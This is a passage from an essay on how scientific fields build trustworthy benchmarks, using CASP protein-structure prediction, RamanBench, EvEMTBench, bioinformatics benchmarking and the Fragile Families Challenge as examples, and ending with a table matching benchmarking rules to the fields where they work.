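A prediction that places 60% of the amino acids within one ångström, 80% within two, 95% within four and 99% within eight scores 83.5.

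In the 2020 round, Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold2, a deep learning system, and the median of the best scores on each target rose above 90. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, write that AlphaFold2 largely solved the problem for single proteins, often with accuracy comparable to experiment. Two of its creators, John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

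CASP made that verdict harder to dismiss than a company announcement about proteins of its own choosing, because DeepMind had not selected the targets or calculated its own score, and it could not have trained on the answers. Jumper and David Baker, both leading developers of prediction methods, now sit on CASP's scientific advisory board. This is formally a conflict of interest, but other people do the scoring.

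The same rules did not produce a breakthrough for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that CASP added in 2022. In the 2024 round's blind assessment of 42 RNA targets, the best deep learning methods did no better than traditional ones, and nearly all predictions were poor unless a related structure was already known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that the public archive has far fewer RNA structures than protein structures to learn from, which blind assessment could not fix.

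### What CASP does when a task becomes too easy

Scores for single proteins rose slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all in 2024. The organisers consider this saturation rather than a failure of the methods, because most predictions already differ from the measurements by about as much as the measurement error. The number of poor predictions kept falling while the best scores stayed level, which fits that view. For complexes, in which several proteins bind together, the average score for predicting the points of contact was about 0.8 out of 1. The organisers had no estimate of the highest achievable score for complexes, but thought it was probably above 0.8.

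CASP17 therefore concentrated on harder problems, such as how antibodies bind to their targets. In its call for targets, CASP tells laboratories that a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold3, the successor to AlphaFold2, can predict it well. Earlier rounds had collected 1,300 targets, but CASP says the narrower focus makes good ones harder to find.

The rule of thumb keeps the test informative but makes the scores harder to interpret. If laboratories follow it, AlphaFold3's average on the new targets will understate how well it does on ordinary proteins. The rule also favours targets whose measured structure is wrong, the same problem that affected Humanity's Last Exam. Measured structures do contain errors, and in 2024 one of the assessors used the predictions to suggest improvements to three of these structures.

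Average scores from different rounds are not directly comparable, because no target appears twice. Where they can, the organisers apply the previous round's criteria again, which shows the effect of a new metric but not of harder targets. Running an old method on the new targets is more informative. In 2024, a server running AlphaFold2 had the same median score on single proteins as AlphaFold3 but scored more than ten points lower on seven targets.

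### Who pays for the answers

*Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a grant record from the US National Institutes of Health, lists an award of $638,990 for 2024, under a grant that ran from 2012 to May 2025. That year's round had 110 research groups, more than 128,000 submissions and 101 targets, so the award comes to about $6,300 per target. The award pays for organisation and scoring. The 56 groups that supplied the targets paid for the measurements, which they were making for their own research. CASP offers these groups a chance to co-author papers about the targets.

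A field can easily copy this arrangement only if its answers become known even without a contest, as tomorrow's temperature does in weather forecasting. Drug design meets this condition less well because companies own many of the measurements. An assessment called D3R tested predictions of how small drug-like molecules bind to proteins, but it is no longer active. CASP took up the task, but in 2024 it relied on four datasets donated by two pharmaceutical companies, and the test would end without such donations.

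CASP also has many separate rankings, so many teams can report a success. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, list several CASP17 first places for a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin. The information came from the supercomputing centre, and one of the first places was in a ranking of automatic servers only. Readers can check the results themselves because CASP publishes the predictions and the scores.

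In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge to repeat CASP's success in another field. Entrants predict how a cell responds when someone alters its genes. According to The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, one of the organisers said that CASP had formalised its prediction task and that they wanted the same progress for virtual cells. Scientists still disagree about whether simulating a cell is workable, so the field lacks an agreed target. The organisers sensibly picked a narrower question that an experiment can answer, though success on it would not show that anyone had simulated a cell.

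### Continuous benchmarking in bioinformatics

Bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer, has many competing methods but often no undisputed answers to test them against. A typical task is to sort thousands of cells into types by gene activity. The developer of a new method usually compares it with older ones in the paper that introduces it, and so chooses the data, metric and settings for every method compared. Other researchers publish more neutral comparisons, but these soon go out of date.

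*Building a continuous benchmarking ecosystem in bioinformatics* (Mallona, Soneson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared benchmarking system. A single file would define each benchmark by listing its datasets, methods, metrics, software versions and settings. Anyone could propose a correction or a new component, the system would run the affected comparisons, and the maintainers would save a snapshot for each release. Analysts could then look only at the datasets that resemble their own.

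The saving in labour could be large. Suppose that researchers develop *n* methods one after another, and that each developer runs the new method and all earlier ones on the same *d* datasets. Together they make

*d* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

runs. A shared system that keeps every result needs only *d* × *n*. With 30 methods and 50 datasets, the totals are 23,250 and 1,500. The real saving would be smaller, because few developers test every rival. But the calculation also shows what a correction costs. A new metric needs no new runs if the system has saved the methods' outputs, while a change to how it prepares the data means repeating all 1,500.

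Somebody has to pay for those runs, and comparisons of speed are fair only if every method runs on the same kind of machine. A central system also needs gatekeepers whom contributors trust to decide whose work gets computing time. Mallona and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks start as small independent projects and move to a central system once the design has matured. This is good advice, because a field would otherwise pay to maintain tests that nobody has yet found useful.

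The lack of a known correct answer is harder to fix. In many bioinformatics tasks, the reference answer comes from another experiment with its own errors, and researchers use several metrics, some of them poorly understood. A method can then rank first because it shares the reference experiment's biases, and updating the benchmark every week wouldn't correct that. Mallona and colleagues accept a single ranking for protein structures, but for most bioinformatics they would rather show which methods suit which data. Their article only argues for such a system and lists its requirements, which can't show that analysts make better choices with it.

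### RamanBench copies the living leaderboard

In Raman spectroscopy, a chemist shines a laser at a sample and records how the energy of a small part of the scattered light changes. The pattern of changes, or spectrum, shows which molecules are present. Researchers use the technique to identify minerals, monitor fermentation and look for signs of disease. Most studies that apply machine learning to Raman spectra have used one or a few datasets and prepared the data in their own way.

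Koddenbrock, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *RamanBench*, brought together 77 datasets with 325,862 spectra and 169 quantities or categories to predict. They fixed the division into training and test data, the metrics and the preparation of the spectra, then compared 28 models. They were following recent benchmarks for data in tables, including one called TabArena, and they copied several rules:

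- Every update that adds data or models, changes the procedure or corrects an error gets a new version number and a changelog. Earlier results stay available.
- Outsiders can propose datasets and models through a written procedure.
- The maintainers run every submitted model themselves, on the same hardware, and examine suspiciously good results. They don't accept models that others can't reproduce.

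An earlier study of five models on three datasets ranked the neural network SANet first. On RamanBench's wider set of classification tasks, SANet finished behind general-purpose models for tables and time series, and behind another network designed for Raman spectra. A researcher relying on those three datasets would have picked the wrong design for most of the others.

RamanBench doesn't meet the condition for hidden answers, because its makers accept only data that anyone can download. To make overfitting harder, they plan to add datasets and to change the test splits and random seeds from time to time. This will also move the scores. The median dataset has 235 spectra, of which a fifth, or 47, are for testing. At 80% accuracy, chance moves a score on 47 items by about

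√(0.8 × 0.2 / 47) ≈ 5.8 percentage points

A new split could change a model's result on one dataset by several points even if the model stayed the same. The maintainers can deal with this by rerunning all the old models, which their rule about reproducible submissions makes possible, but they will need computing time for each new version.

Koddenbrock and colleagues say that their safeguards depend on active maintenance. The two named maintainers, at two Berlin universities, are also the benchmark's lead authors, and research grants pay for the work. The version in the paper is 0.1, and it is too early to judge whether outsiders will correct the data or whether anyone will take over when the grants end.

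### EvEMTBench numbers each part separately

When lightning strikes a power line or a tree falls on it, protective equipment has to detect the fault and disconnect the line within a fraction of a second, while ignoring harmless disturbances. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2026) is a benchmark that tests machine learning methods for this job on simulated measurements from four electricity grids. Its 24 scored tasks include detecting a fault and estimating how far along the line it lies.

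Their main safeguard against contamination is to keep all windows from the same simulated event on the same side of the split between training and test data, and their software checks the split before it scores anything. Each window holds the 50 milliseconds of measurements that a method sees at a time and starts five milliseconds after the one before, so neighbouring windows share 90% of their contents. A random split would have left an almost identical copy of nearly every test window in the training data.

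Under the version rule, a change to the labels, the windows, the metrics or the data split requires a new version. Adding a grid or a model doesn't, because it leaves existing scores unchanged. When the makers revised the tests of how well a method transfers between grids, they numbered those tests 1.1.0 but kept 1.0.0 for the tests within a single grid. Like MTEB's separate version numbers, this preserves every old score that is still valid. Users have to quote the version of each result, not just that of the benchmark.

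Version numbers can't make a simulation realistic. When the makers changed the operating conditions on one grid, the learned model that had done best in validation signalled a fault almost every time. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on faulty and fault-free windows, was 0.499, while guessing gives 0.5. A conventional rule, which signals a fault when the current exceeds a threshold, scored 0.916. Oelhaf and colleagues warn that even good results on their data don't show that a method is ready for a real grid.

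The test data are public, and the makers say that competitive use may eventually require hidden data. They could add it more easily than most benchmark stewards because they can run the simulator again and keep the results private. The only scores published so far come from their own reference models, so the rules have not been tested by outside competitors with a reason to bend them.

MLCommons is trying to spread quality control across the sciences by rating existing benchmarks. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (Hawks, von Laszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a catalogue to which anyone can propose a benchmark. Reviewers give each benchmark up to five points in each of six categories: software, problem description, data, metrics, reference solution and documentation. An average of at least 4.5, or 27 points out of 30, earns an endorsement. Reviewers give no points for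 having a maintainer, correcting wrong answers or keeping test data private. The endorsement is good evidence that a newcomer can run the benchmark, but a steward could earn it and then abandon the benchmark. That is a real risk in technical fields, because many medical benchmarks have no clear maintenance plan.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge met nearly all the conditions for a trustworthy contest, but its predictions were still poor. It grew out of a study in which researchers interviewed 4,242 families in large American cities, many with unmarried parents, six times over 15 years. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* recounts that Salganik and colleagues held the challenge in 2017 and published their main analysis in 2020.

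Entrants received data from the earlier interviews, with 12,942 features, about three times the number of families. They had to predict up to six outcomes when the children were 15, including school grades, perseverance and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The organisers scored the entries against still-unpublished data from the latest interviews. Submissions came from 160 teams and ranged from conventional statistics to many kinds of machine learning.

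The score compared each prediction *ŷ*ᵢ with the true outcome *y*ᵢ and with *ȳ*, the average in the training data:

*R*² = 1 − Σᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

A model scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if it predicts the average for everyone. The best models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job. The score of 0.19 means that, with thousands of facts about each child's life, the best model for grades had a root mean square error 10% lower than that from predicting the average (√0.81 = 0.9).

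The contest didn't reliably identify the best model either. When the organisers resampled the test data, a different model came first at predicting grades more than half the time. Simple models with a few variables often did about as well as complicated ones. Because the answers were hidden and there were 160 entrants, sociologists could trust the finding that all the methods were weak, which was more useful to them than the ranking.

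Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had got wrong, and found several possible reasons for the weakness. Some survey answers were too coarse or contained mistakes, and some important facts were missing, such as one girl's strong network of support outside her immediate family. Better surveys could correct these problems, but they could not capture other causes, such as events after the last survey interview.

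### From a score to a scientific claim

It is tempting to conclude from the challenge that nobody can predict how a child's life will turn out. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* argues that no benchmark score supports such a claim by itself. If *M* is the measured score of a set of models *F*, *A* is a set of added assumptions and *I* is the claim, the argument has the form

*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

The symbol ∧ means "and". Anyone who makes the claim has to state the assumptions and give evidence for them. The paper adapts this approach from the theory of psychological testing, and it distinguishes five kinds of claim:

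| Claim | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| The model would score about the same on new data from the same source | The test data are independent of the model, come at random from one source, and are numerous enough |
| It would do about as well on other relevant benchmarks | Results hold up on related problems, data and metrics |
| It is that good at the task itself | The problem, data and metric represent the task |
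| Nobody could do much better | The models are varied, the data ample, and the relevant causes measured |
| People should act on the model's predictions | The rule for acting reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful side effects |

A broad claim usually depends on several assumptions at once. For ImageNet, the claim that better scores mean progress in recognising images holds only for rankings, because the accuracy figures don't carry over to other image collections. The metric is also a weak match for the task. If a photograph's official label is "miniature schnauzer", a model gets full credit for guessing that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, but no credit for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, plus a mailbox and a street sign that are in the picture.

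The Fragile Families Challenge does not establish that life outcomes are unpredictable, because its data did not meet the assumptions behind that claim. The sample was small for the number of features, and interviews showed that relevant causes were missing. Other researchers have also predicted some outcomes much better, scoring 0.53 on the same scale for the hourly wages of people in their forties. The paper therefore concludes only that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, especially for young people in disadvantaged groups. This is still a strong reason for governments to be cautious about allocating help by algorithm.

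Every scientific inference needs assumptions, but the scheme is still useful in practice because it helps a critic look for the weakest one instead of attacking or defending the benchmark as a whole. It doesn't set a standard for how much evidence is enough. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a claim may be true even if one of them fails.

CASP, which tests protein structure prediction, can use only proteins whose structures laboratories manage to measure, so even a perfect record is weaker evidence about proteins that resist measurement. A researcher who downloads a benchmark usually can't check what the selection left out, because the steward chose the data. A field that borrows rules about hiding answers and numbering versions should therefore also require stewards to publish how they selected their items.

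### Matching rules to fields

The table lists the rules most worth borrowing, with a field in which the necessary condition holds or fails.

| Rule | Why it works | Condition it needs | Where the condition holds or fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the answers until entries are in | Nobody can train on them or tune a method to them | Answers that arrive later, or a trusted keeper | Holds for protein structures. Fails for RamanBench, which uses only public data |
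| Have non-competitors do the scoring | Entrants can't choose flattering data or metrics | Experts with time and no entry of their own | Holds at CASP. Often fails in bioinformatics, where developers test their own methods |
| Publish one ranking | A large improvement is hard to dismiss | An agreed target and reliable answers | Holds for single proteins. Fails for many bioinformatics tasks |
| Number each version | Users don't mix scores from different tests | A steward who records every change | Holds so far in power-system protection, where the benchmark is new |
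| Update continuously | New methods and corrections enter without everyone repeating the work | Cheap runs and paid upkeep | Uncertain in bioinformatics. Fails for medical benchmarks that nobody maintains |
| Replace tasks that have become too easy | The test keeps telling good methods apart | A steady supply of new items with answers | Holds for protein structures, though hard targets are becoming scarce |
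| Treat the best score as the limit of what is possible | Many varied attempts have failed to do better | Ample data that include the relevant causes | Fails for the life outcomes of teenagers |
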